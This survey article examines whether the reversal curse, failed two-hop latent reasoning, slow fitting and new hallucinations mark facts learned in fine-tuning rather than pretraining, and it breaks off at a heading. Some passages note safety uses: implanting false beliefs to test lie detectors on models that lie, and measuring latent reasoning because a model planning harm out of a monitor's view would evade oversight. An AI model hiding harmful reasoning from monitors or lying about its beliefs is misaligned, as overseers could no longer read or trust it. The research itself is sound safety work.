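# Behavioural signatures that separate fine-tuned knowledge from pretrained knowledge

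## Early and late learning, and what counts as a signature

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It learns most of its facts in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. It can learn more in fine-tuning, when developers or researchers train the same network further on a much smaller set of texts or question-answer pairs. Since about 2023, researchers have reported that models often recall facts learned in fine-tuning in one direction only, fail to combine them, learn them slowly, and afterwards make more mistakes about facts they already had. A behavioural signature would be a pattern in a model's behaviour that shows whether it is using a fact from fine-tuning or one from pretraining. It is an open question whether any of these four patterns qualifies, because pretrained facts show some of the same failures.

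### How a model stores a fact and gets it back out

The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pretraining repeats this across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning often applies the same rule to a few thousand documents, or only to the answers in a set of question-answer pairs. When it does, the two stages share a learning rule but differ in timing, in the amount and kind of text, and in how much the model has already learned.

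In experiments, researchers usually represent knowledge as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, located in, France). Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, took triples from the public database Wikidata and turned each into a question, such as "Where is Paris located?" A triple leaves out most of what people mean by knowing about Paris, but it makes recall easy to score.

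Current language models are mostly transformers, a design that passes each token up through a stack of layers. At every layer the token has a hidden state, a list of numbers, and the layer adds two corrections to it:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$. The attention block produces $a_i^{\ell}$ and brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward block produces $m_i^{\ell}$ and works on one token at a time. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the feed-forward block to a switchboard that receives features of "Golden Gate" and outputs associated facts.

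Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, recall facts. They used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models correctly continued with "Apple". First, early feed-forward blocks add information associated with the subject to the hidden state of its last token. By the upper layers, nearly half of the fifty tokens most readable from that hidden state were related to the subject. Next, information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the end of the prompt. Finally, attention blocks in higher layers use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's hidden state. Cutting the attention links from the end of the prompt to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.

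Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that factual recall relied more on early feed-forward layers in GPT and LLaMA models, but more on early attention blocks in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen.

This mechanism helps explain two of the four oddities, regardless of when the model learned the fact. Recall starts from the subject, so a prompt that names only Apple triggers a different lookup, which may not return Beats Music. When a question needs two lookups, the second has to happen in a later layer than the first, because the computation runs through the layers once per token.

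### Implanted facts and why anyone wants a signature

An implanted fact is a claim, true or false, that researchers teach a model after pretraining. A natural fact is a real-world fact that the model learned in pretraining. Safety researchers implant facts to build test cases. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests that a model that believes something false, and also lies about it, would be a good test of a lie detector. But if the model merely repeats a trained sentence, a detector that works on it may not work on a model that holds the belief in the ordinary way.

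The most common method is synthetic document fine-tuning. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) wrote a description of a world in which the fact is true, then had a language model expand it into documents such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They fine-tuned the target model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, using the same next-token objective as pretraining. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used a variation of this method to train 25 models on one fact each, with 10,000 documents per fact.

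Fine-tuning does not always implant a fact successfully. In *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reports a common problem in which a model answers direct questions about the implanted fact correctly, but then carries out a task where the fact matters as if it had never been trained on it. Testing only direct recall would miss this failure.

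A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's hidden states instead of its answers. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) compressed the hidden state at a subject such as "Paris" to 16 numbers and fitted a linear classifier to predict the place's continent. They then tested it on places left out of its training data. Other researchers train probes to separate true statements from false ones. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it.

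Probes need access to the model's internals. Behavioural signatures need only its answers, or its record during training, and there are four candidates:

1. Direction: after training only on text in which A comes before B, the model fails to recall A from B, a failure known as the reversal curse.
2. Combination: the model states two facts correctly but fails a two-hop question, whose answer needs both facts joined by a bridge entity that the question does not name, unless it writes out the steps.
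3. Speed: the model needs more training to fit unknown facts, which it never stated correctly before fine-tuning, than facts it already knew.
4. Hallucination: once it has fitted the new facts, the model gives more wrong answers about its pre-existing knowledge.

### What makes a behaviour a signature

A behaviour is a signature of late learning if it is more probable for late facts than for early facts that match them in every other respect. The last clause does most of the work. Write $x$ for everything about a fact except when the model learned it: how often the text mentioned it, in what words, and so on. For a test that a fact can fail, the strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio:

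$$LR = \frac{P(\text{fail} \mid \text{late}, x)}{P(\text{fail} \mid \text{early}, x)}$$

A ratio above 1 makes the failure a signature in the strict sense. A ratio barely above 1 makes it a useless one.

How well a test identifies late facts depends on which pretrained facts they are compared with. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of late facts and 20% of frequently mentioned pretrained facts fail a test of reversed recall. The ratio is 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5, so an investigator who began with even odds that a fact was late would move to about 82% after seeing it fail. If 85% of rarely mentioned pretrained facts also fail, the ratio against those is 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06, and the same investigator would move only from 50% to 51%. In this example, the first comparison mostly measured how often the training text mentioned each fact.

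Passing the test is also weak evidence, though slightly stronger than failing it. In the rare-fact comparison, 10% of late facts pass, compared with 15% of early ones, so a pass lowers the investigator's probability that a fact was learned late from 50% to 40%.

Whether a late-learned fact should be compared with rare or common pretrained facts depends on how the model learned it. A fact that the model met in thirty paraphrases should be compared with rare ones. A fact implanted with 40,000 documents has had more exposure than most facts on the internet, so by count alone it should be compared with common ones.

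### What has to match

At least six properties belong in $x$: the number of exposures, the variety of wording, the order in which the text mentions the two entities, the format (documents or questions), whether the entity is new to the model, and whether the fact conflicts with what the model already learned. Each can produce or hide a failure even if the timing of learning has no effect.

The effect of exposure has been studied the longest. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% to above 55% as that count went from 10 to 10,000. They also trained a smaller model without the relevant documents, and its accuracy on those questions dropped, so the link is probably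 causal. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found the same dependence on frequency across languages, from early in pretraining onwards.

The effect of repeating a fact also depends on how much its wording varies. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained models on invented biographies and found that without paraphrasing or reshuffling, the models could memorise the text and still fail to answer questions about it. A later part of the series, also called *Physics of Language Models* (2023), reports 96.6% accuracy with five wordings per person and shuffled sentences, and 9.7% with a single version. The models learned these facts in pretraining, but anyone who saw only the 9.7% might well have blamed fine-tuning. Synthetic documents can have this problem on a large scale, since one model writes them all. Apollo at one point found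 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in its synthetic data.

The direction test is unfair if the pretraining text mentions a couple in both orders but the fine-tuning text mentions them in only one. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, note that other researchers have observed the reversal curse in pretrained models as well as fine-tuned ones.

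The format of the training text also affects how well a model learns facts in fine-tuning. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 models on the same kinds of facts in several formats, with about the same amount of text in each. Models trained on question-answer pairs did better than those trained on encyclopedia-style articles on almost every test, even when the test required filling a gap in such an article. So a study that implants facts through articles and tests them with questions puts the fine-tuned knowledge at a disadvantage because of its format, regardless of when the model learned it.

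The evidence on new entities is mixed. Zhao and colleagues built each fictional entity to parallel a real one and found that the type of entity made little difference to how well the model learned facts about it. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found that how much the model forgot old facts depended heavily on the names of the new entities. New facts about invented places with city-like names made the model forget facts about real entities, while a million new facts about random strings of characters caused almost no forgetting. Gekhman and colleagues had avoided invented facts because they were concerned that these might behave differently from real ones.

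Conflict with prior knowledge is the confound most specific to implanted facts, since many of them are deliberately false. Such a fact may fail because it contradicts something the model learned earlier, rather than because it was learned late. In a study of how deeply models believe implanted facts, Slocum and colleagues sorted the facts by plausibility, from news events after the model's training data ends to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and found that claims like the gravity one were brittle. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025) found that increasing the number of contradicting facts taught to a small GPT-2 model from 10 to 1,000 did more damage to its old knowledge.

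The list of six is incomplete. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) adds the size of the weight update. In its experiments, 24 training steps on one repeated sentence moved the weights further than 24 steps on varied examples, so a researcher who changes the wording also changes how far the weights move.

Researchers who cannot match facts by design can adjust for differences afterwards. Mehri and Schütze worked only with pretrained facts and asked which ones a model can use to learn something new. They taught models arbitrary labels, such as "crab" for Paris, and tested whether the models also gave "crab" for Munich, another European city. This worked better for relations that a probe could read more easily, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 across the models. After they controlled for recall, subject frequency and the numbers of subjects and answers, the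 correlations were still 0.70 to 0.82. They also found that pretrained facts do not all behave alike, because models recall some of them well but cannot use them to learn anything new.

A perfect match is probably impossible with an existing model, because nobody can find a natural fact about an entity that was not in the model's training data. The alternative is to train models from scratch and vary only the timing. Timing itself may matter. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work in which behaviours learned in pretraining were harder to remove than those learned later.

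### Signatures of the fact and signatures of the process

Direction and combination are properties of the stored fact, and an investigator with a finished model and no training records can test both by asking questions. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, give a good reason to count combination as such a property. Their fine-tuned models recalled at least 97% of new facts but answered only 5% to 18% of questions that chained two of them. Copying an entity's hidden state from one layer to a more suitable one at least doubled the chained score. Since the copying added no information, the fact was already in the model, but in a place where the second lookup could not use it.

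Only someone who observed the training can measure how fast a model learned. The usual comparison of learning speeds also doesn't meet the definition of a signature, which requires a contrast between late and early learning. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) found that a model finished learning partly familiar medical terms by the tenth pass over the data but was still learning unfamiliar ones at the twentieth. The model learned both groups during fine-tuning, so the result contrasts familiar and unfamiliar facts instead.

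When a model learns new facts in fine-tuning, it can start to hallucinate about other facts it already knew. In the experiments of Kaplan and colleagues, accuracy on held-out known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. Accuracy held steady when they left the unknown facts out of training. An investigator needs the model's answers from both before and after fine-tuning to detect this drop. Even then, the investigator can infer from the errors that the model learned something new, but not which of its facts are new.

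## Recall that works in only one direction

In the reversal curse, a model trained on text that runs only from A to B can produce B from A but not A from B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, gave the failure its name and held it to a strict standard. They trained models on sentences that put a name before a description. They then compared the probability of the right name $n$, given the description $d$, with that of a random name $n'$:

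$$P(n \mid d) \approx P(n' \mid d)$$

If the model had learned even a weak link from the description back to the name, the left side would be higher. A model that ranked the right name tenth out of thousands would have poor recall but would not show the reversal curse in this sense.

### Valid inverses and word swaps

The shorthand "A is B" is slightly misleading, because most relations no longer hold when the two sides are swapped. "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" stays true when swapped because it states an identity. But Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, and Tom Cruise is not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's mother, so a model should give the swapped sentence a low probability. The valid inverse, "Tom Cruise is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son", also changes the relation word. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin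 and colleagues (2026) therefore count only questions that make sense in reverse and whose answers follow from the fact the model learned.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that using an inverse relation word is also not enough to make a question a reversal. Suppose the training text contains only "A is the father of B".

| Question | Answer | Relation word | Order |
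|---|---|---|---|
| A is the father of whom? | B | same | forward |
| Who is the son of A? | B | inverse | forward |
| Who is the father of B? | A | same | reverse |
| B is the son of whom? | A | inverse | reverse |

The reversal curse concerns only questions that name B and have A as the answer. "Who is the son of A?" is not one of these, although it sounds like a reversal, because it names A and the answer is B, the same order as in the training sentence.

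### The experiment with invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about fictional people, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that the random pairing kept the facts from conflicting with anything in the pretraining text. Thirty facts always appeared with the name first and thirty others with the description first, each in 30 paraphrases. Another thirty appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model might learn that such facts can be reversed.

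When the description came first in training, the largest GPT-3 model produced the name from the description 96.7% of the time, and the description from the name 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it produced the description from the name 50.0% of the time, and the name from the description 0.0% of the time. The 50% is low partly because the scoring required an exact match, which is harder for a long description than for a name. Across twelve training runs at four model sizes, no statistical test found a difference between the probabilities the models gave to the right name and to a random one in the reverse direction.

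The failure persisted with more data. A small GPT-3 model trained on 100 facts per group, with 100 paraphrases of each, scored 99.9% in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse on the facts that put the description first. The failure also occurs outside biographies. Llama-1 models trained on instructions that paired a question with an answer answered more than 80% of the held-out questions correctly if the instruction had put the question first, and fewer than 7% if it had put the answer first.

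When the prompt stated the fact in one order, GPT-3 models of every size gave the reverse 97% to 100% of the time, so the failure is in retrieving the answer from the weights rather than in making the inference.

### Pretrained facts fail too

The experiment includes no pretrained facts for comparison, so it is weaker evidence for a signature of fine-tuning than it appears on its own. Other evidence suggests that recall of pretrained facts can also work in only one direction.

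Berglund and colleagues ran a second test on GPT-4 without any fine-tuning. They asked it to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. GPT-4 was right 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked it ten times to name a child of each parent, and the celebrity came up at least once for 33% of the pairs, though a caption in the same paper has 28%. The usual summary, 79% against 33%, understates the gap because the reversed questions covered only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the forward direction, so the forward score on those pairs is 100% by construction.

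This test is less direct than the one with invented people. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training text put the parent first, and Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from this test tentative. A famous name also identifies one person, while a celebrity's mother may share her name with many people and appears in far less text, so even a model that stored every fact symmetrically might do worse when starting from her name. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid discussing private individuals, but that can't fully explain the gap, because Llama-1 models without such training had the same one.

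*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) avoids the problem of famous and obscure names. An influence function estimates how much one more training text would change the probability of a given output, without retraining the model. The researchers applied it to pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters. They invented a Republic of Astrobia, whose first president was Zorald Pfaff, and tested which texts would help a model complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was". Texts that mentioned the office before the name had high influence across many wordings, while texts that put the name first had much less. Deleting the office from the name-first texts did not change their influence, so what influence they had came from the string "Zorald Pfaff" and not from its link to the presidency. Order also mattered in translation, where putting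 the Mandarin before the English cut a text's influence on English-to-Mandarin translation by at least a factor of ten. These are estimates of small changes around a finished model, and the researchers acknowledge that a full training run might learn something the estimates miss.

The strongest evidence comes from models whose whole training text is known. Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained models on 100,000 invented biographies, each of which began with the person's name. They then trained the models to answer reversed questions ("Who was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton?") about half of the people and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was near zero, even when the question listed all six facts about the person and the model only had to give a first name. Accuracy also stayed near zero when the pretraining text included five wordings of each biography with shuffled sentences, which had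 been enough to fix ordinary recall. It rose only when they moved the name later in the biography, so that some of the facts came before it.

They also gave GPT-4 sentences from *Pride and Prejudice*. It produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. The internet must hold many copies of the novel, but they all have the sentences in the same order.

### Why next-token training leaves one direction out

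Take the sentence "A is the father of B" and treat each name, and the relation $r$ between them, as a single token. The model makes one prediction per token, so its loss has three terms:

$$L = -\log P(A) - \log P(r \mid A) - \log P(B \mid A, r)$$

Reducing the first term teaches the model how often a sentence starts with A, and reducing the second teaches it what tends to follow A. Reducing the third teaches it the fact, by changing the weights so that A and "is the father of" together make B more probable. Answering "Who is the father of B?" depends on $P(A \mid B, r)$, with B in the context and A as the target. The loss contains no such term, because B had not yet appeared whenever A was the target.

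A statistician could recover the missing quantity with Bayes' rule, since $P(A \mid B, r)$ is proportional to $P(A)\,P(r \mid A)\,P(B \mid A, r)$, but would have to compute this product for every possible A and compare the results. A transformer that answers immediately computes forwards from the tokens it has, without calculating or comparing these products.

Berglund and colleagues suggest that learning to predict B from A leaves no link from B to A because the training update is "myopic", meaning that it depends on predicting B now, not on whether the model will later have to predict A from B. The influence-function study offers an explanation based on the network's structure. The lower layers process the tokens that the model has already read, while the upper layers work out the next token. In "George Washington was the first President", the lower layers process the name and the upper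 layers produce the office. The reversed question needs the lower layers to process the office and the upper layers to produce the name, but the two sets of layers share no weights.

The asymmetry is exact in the one-layer transformer analysed in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026). In this model, a single table of weights records how strongly each input entity supports each output entity. Training on forward facts fills in the cells that lead from each A to its B, but in the cells that lead from B to the candidates for A, the right answer gets the same weight as the wrong ones. Berglund and colleagues measured the same flat probability in GPT-3.

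Another possible explanation is that the models never learn that "father" and "son" are inverses. Zhu and colleagues designed a controlled study to separate the two explanations. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on text about made-up families, using inverse relations such as father and son and symmetric ones such as friend. Most families appeared with both statements ("A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A"), so the models had many examples from which to learn the rule. For the test families, the text included only one of the two statements.

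After training only on "A is the father of B", the models answered "Who is the son of A?" with more than 95% accuracy under the best conditions, so they had learned the rule linking the two relations. Accuracy was far lower when the question supplied B and asked for A, and it dropped by a similar amount for symmetric relations such as "friend". The symmetric result is the most telling because "friend" has no separate inverse for a model to misunderstand, so accuracy should not have dropped there if missing semantics caused the failure.

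Zhu and colleagues also gave the models facts about people's jobs in both orders ("chef is the job of A", "A's job is chef"). Forward and reverse accuracy on these facts were nearly identical. They built all the text from templates and did not check for the gap in models pretrained on ordinary text, so the result identifies the cause only in a small, simplified setting. It is consistent with what other researchers have found in larger settings.

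### Training the model to predict the missing name

If the problem is that the model never has to predict A from B, a different training method should fix it, and several methods have helped. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on each text twice, once as written and once with the word order reversed but the names left intact, and the models did much better on reversal tasks. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which scored 0% on a reversal task, with GLM, which is pretrained to fill in blanks and scored about 80%. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points.

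Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked at what such cures do inside the model. They compared three training objectives:

- Next-token prediction, the standard method.
- Masked language modelling, which hides some tokens and trains the model to restore them from the text on both sides.
- Next-token prediction with masked copies. The model first reads the sentence with some tokens hidden, then has to write it out in full. If the copy hides A, the model has B in its context when it comes to write A.

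They used four benchmarks. The simplest has 1,000 abstract entities and 20 relations, and they trained models on it from scratch. The other three are for pretrained models: comparisons between nonsense words ("femp are more dangerous than glon"), the invented celebrities of Berglund and colleagues, and a hierarchy of nonsense categories modelled on real ones such as dogs and mammals. In each case the training text gave many facts in both directions and the test facts in only one. Standard next-token training scored near 0% in reverse, and both masking methods did better. Coda-Forno and colleagues give exact scores for three of the benchmarks:

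| Benchmark | Masked language modelling | Next-token with masked copies | Either method, A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract entities | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

For the runs in the last column, the model was still trained with masking, but the masks never fell on A, the entity the reversed question asks for. Accuracy dropped to zero in all of these runs. Seeing text on both sides therefore doesn't help unless the model also has to produce A from it.

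Hiding A alone was almost enough for the method with masked copies, but masked language modelling worked reliably on the abstract entities only when the masks sometimes fell on A and sometimes on B. In another run, Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid B during training, then asked the model for B in the ordinary forward direction. It scored 0%, although B had been visible at every training step.

The difference between the two masking columns is harder to interpret. On the language benchmarks, the masked language model was BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, and the other was a version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion. They differ in design and pretraining, so the scores don't show which objective is better.

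### Two entries for one fact

A model that answers in both directions might store the fact once, in a form that serves either question, or store two separate entries, one for each question. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for signs of the single form in the states inside the feed-forward blocks just before the model answers.

They first measured the distance between the states for a fact and its reverse, averaged over 20 facts, and found that it stayed large under both masking methods. They then tested whether a consistent offset leads from a fact to its reverse, as one does from "king" to "queen" in older word-embedding models. They subtracted the state for each reversed fact from the state for the forward one, did the same for pairs of different facts, and trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds of difference apart. With masked copies, the probe could not distinguish reversals from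 pairs of unrelated facts. With masked language modelling, it mostly confused reversals with pairs of different facts about the same entity.

Both results are consistent with the model storing the fact as two separate entries, but neither proves that it does. At the chosen point the model is about to output B in one case and A in the other, so its states must differ somewhat. A shared form of the fact could exist earlier in the computation, or the route from a fact to its reverse could be nonlinear, which Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge. The two measurements also differ in their details, since the model trained with masked copies groups facts about the same entity more closely than BERT does when measured by distance, but less closely when measured by the probe.

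The models learned more than that A and B go together. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", a model never answered "femp" when asked what glon are more dangerous than. It had learned the valid inverse, that glon are less dangerous than femp, but not the false statement made by swapping the two words.

Theoretical work on masked diffusion models, which write text by filling in masked positions in any order, seems at first to support a single shared entry. Zhu and colleagues found almost no gap between forward and reverse questions in a model of this kind. Jeon and colleagues ask why masking should achieve that. Hiding A in "A is B" trains the model to find A to the left of B, whereas the reversed question leaves a gap to the right of B. In a one-layer model, they show, the support that B gives to A as the answer is a product:

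$$\alpha_{i,j}\, Y_{A,B}$$

Here $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention from the gap at position $i$ to B at position $j$, and $Y_{A,B}$ is the stored strength of the link from B to A. Position affects the attention but not the stored link. Training with the gap on the left raises $Y_{A,B}$, and the model can use the same value to answer a question with the gap on the right.

The two word orders share storage for the link from B to A. The link from A to B is a different number, $Y_{B,A}$, and training on one link does not set the other. The theory is compatible with two entries per fact.

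Passing a reversal test does not show that a model has a unified representation of a fact. Berglund and colleagues cite earlier work in which editing a fact inside a model changed it in only one direction. Anyone who wants to change what a model believes may therefore need to edit each direction separately, even if the model passes the test.

### The identity bridge

Until recently, the remedies either changed the training objective or put reversed text into the data. Ma and colleagues found one that does neither. They fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with a billion parameters on 100 randomly matched couples, using three kinds of question:

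1. "The name of Alice's husband is?" with the answer "Bob", repeated six times.
2. "The wife of Alice's husband is?" with the answer "Alice".
3. "The name of Bob is?" with the answer "Bob".

The second and third kinds are the identity bridge. They contain only statements that are true by definition, and the statement that Bob's wife is Alice never appears in the training data. Yet the model answered "The wife of Bob is?" correctly about half the time, compared with almost never after training on the forward facts alone. It did about as well on questions about parents and children.

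This shows that the reversal curse is not an absolute limit of models that read from left to right. It is still consistent with the finding of Coda-Forno and colleagues, because the second question makes Alice a prediction target after the words "wife" and "Alice's husband", and the latter phrase stands in for Bob. Ma and colleagues also tried a simpler bridge, "The name of Alice is? Alice". Alice is a target there too, but nothing in the context points to Bob, and the model never learned the reversal. To learn it, the model apparently has to predict A from B or from something it treats as B.

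The remedy is fragile. Many of the remaining errors occurred because the model learned to copy the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife was Bob. Success also fell as names got longer, from nearly 100% for one token to about 50% for two and about 10% for three. Changing the strength of weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small, moved accuracy between 12% and 55%.

### The gap in more recent models

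The gap has narrowed since GPT-4 but has not closed. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on direct and reversed questions about facts from pretraining. All except Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled fewer facts in reverse. GPT-5 scored 82.9% on direct questions and 74% on reversed ones. Letting the models reason before they answered reduced the gap.

The disadvantage on reversed questions disappeared in multiple choice. Nine of the models did better on reversed questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* concludes that models store the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one.

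That conclusion doesn't follow, because these scores would be expected whether a model holds the fact in both directions or only one. If the question is who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, and Tom Cruise is one of four options, a model that knows only the forward fact can check who each option's mother is. Multiple choice makes the Bayes' rule calculation above much easier by cutting the candidates from everyone in the world to four. Written reasoning can help in the same way, by letting a model propose candidates and check them. Allen-Zhu and Li saw GPT-4 do something similar to find the Bible verse before a given one. It wrote down the verse number, subtracted one, and found the verse with that number.

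### What a failed reversal reveals

The ideal experiment would take one model and vary both when it learned a fact and whether the text gave the fact in one order or both. Separate studies fill in most of the cells:

| | One order in training | Both orders in training |
|---|---|---|
| Learned in pretraining | near 0% in reverse (Allen-Zhu and Li) | reverse about equal to forward (Zhu and colleagues) |
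| Learned in fine-tuning | near 0% in reverse (Berglund and colleagues) | trained, but left out of the test (Berglund and colleagues) |

In the left-hand column, models almost always fail to recall a fact in reverse if they have seen it in only one order, whether they saw it early or late in training. The likelihood ratio between early and late is therefore about 1. The result for the empty cell is unlikely to be surprising, because when the text gives a fact in both orders, every question about it is a forward one.

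The test can still seem strong when the comparison is wrong. GPT-5 misses 26% of reversed questions about pretrained facts. If a fact fine-tuned in one order fails almost every time, the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.26, or about 3.8, which would take an investigator from even odds to a 79% probability that the fact came from fine-tuning. This figure is rough because the models and questions differ. All of this apparent evidence arises because much of the pretraining text is available in both orders.

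Facts added in fine-tuning often appear in only one order, partly because researchers tend to reuse their templates. Developers who fine-tune on questions and answers also commonly compute the loss on the answers alone. Coda-Forno and colleagues note that the model then reads the entities in the questions without learning to produce them as reliably. But a fact implanted through forty thousand synthetic documents may well pass a test of recall in both directions, because the documents will probably mention its entities in both orders. Many pretrained facts should also fail the test. Golovneva and colleagues point out that the problem persists after trillions of tokens of training because most facts are rare, and a rare fact may never have appeared in the reverse order.

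The test is therefore most informative for well-known facts, which pretraining text would almost certainly have stated in both orders. A failure on an obscure fact is very weak evidence about when the model learned it.

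## Combining two facts without written reasoning

"In which city was Russ's spouse born?" is a two-hop question. A model can answer it if it knows that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Hay is the bridge entity, which the question does not name. A model that is allowed to write out its reasoning can begin with "Russ is married to Hay". Hay's name is then in the text, and the model only has to recall where Hay was born. In latent reasoning, the model answers immediately, so it has to identify Hay and then recall Hay's birthplace without writing down the intermediate step. Both lookups run in the same direction as the training text, so the reversal curse does not explain why this is hard.

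Balesni and colleagues studied this problem because it matters for monitoring. If models could not combine even two facts without writing out their reasoning, a model planning something harmful would probably have to reason in text that a monitor could read. Real facts are a poor test of this ability because a model may name Yoko Ono as the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" only because a lot of text mentions her and the song together. Using invented facts in separate documents rules out that explanation.

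### Two implanted facts

Russ, Hay and Showing form one of 693 invented triplets, each consisting of a person, a spouse and the spouse's birthplace. For 450 of the triplets, the training data contained the marriage, the birthplace and the two-hop question, answered both with and without written steps. For the other 243, it contained only the marriage and the birthplace. Each item had 30 paraphrases, for a total of 68,580 question-answer pairs. Because the models practised two-hop questions on the 450 triplets, an unfamiliar question format can't explain a failure on the other 243.

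Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on this data. The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly and could usually combine them by writing out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was at chance.

Accuracy could miss partial learning, for example if a model often ranked the right city second. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers therefore also compared the loss on the right answers with the loss on the same answers shuffled among the questions. The two losses were nearly identical throughout training, so the models gave the right city no more probability than any other city in the test. Removing the demonstrations from the training data did not change this result.

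Models may fail because they store the two facts in the wrong order of layers. The second lookup has to happen in a later layer than the first, so a model that stores Russ's marriage to Hay in layer 20 and Hay's birthplace in layer 10 identifies Hay too late to look up the birthplace. But if models stored facts in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in a workable order, and accuracy should be about 50%. Balesni and colleagues also tested this explanation by training Llama on the marriages while updating only layers 0 to 12, then on the birthplaces while updating only layers 12 to 24, then on the two-hop demonstrations while updating every layer. After two rounds of this training, the loss was slightly lower but still close to chance.

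The researchers also tried to train the model to find Hay. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded the hidden state at the end of the phrase "Russ's spouse" for resembling Hay, or for making the name Hay easy to read off. The model learned to do this for the people in the demonstrations, but not for the people in the test. This result is therefore weaker than the one on layer order, because the experiment couldn't show whether finding the spouse would have been enough to answer the test questions.

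The models did better when each training document contained both facts, with the marriage first. Llama then scored above chance without written steps, even when the facts of three other couples came between the marriage and the birthplace. With ten other couples in between, its accuracy fell back to chance, though its loss stayed better than random. Balesni and colleagues suggest that training on such a document makes Russ directly predictive of the city, Showing, so the model may not need the spouse, Hay. A model that had learned only which cities share a document with Russ would also beat chance.

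Llama could also sometimes combine the two facts when they were in the prompt among facts about ten other couples, where it didn't have to retrieve anything from its weights.

### One implanted fact and one natural fact

In another experiment, Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on facts that link invented people to real things, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". They then asked about the real thing without naming it, for instance who created Nadia's favourite language. To answer, the model had to combine the fine-tuned fact with one from pretraining, that Martin Odersky created Scala.

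The experiment used 17 sets of about 20 facts each and 63 types of question. The model recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the natural ones, and it answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions without written steps. The model is unlikely to combine two facts if it doesn't know one of them, so the realistic ceiling was about 65%, and its score was nearly a third of that. Scores varied widely between types of entity.

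A fact learned late can therefore take part in latent reasoning. A shortcut cannot explain the result, because Nadia appears only in the fine-tuning data. The researchers found that the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the use of paraphrases did not explain the contrast with Russ and Hay. The mixed case is probably more important for anyone who implants facts, because most uses of an implanted fact combine it with things the model already knew, as when a Fermi estimate takes the fact as an input.

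### The bridge entity as output and as input

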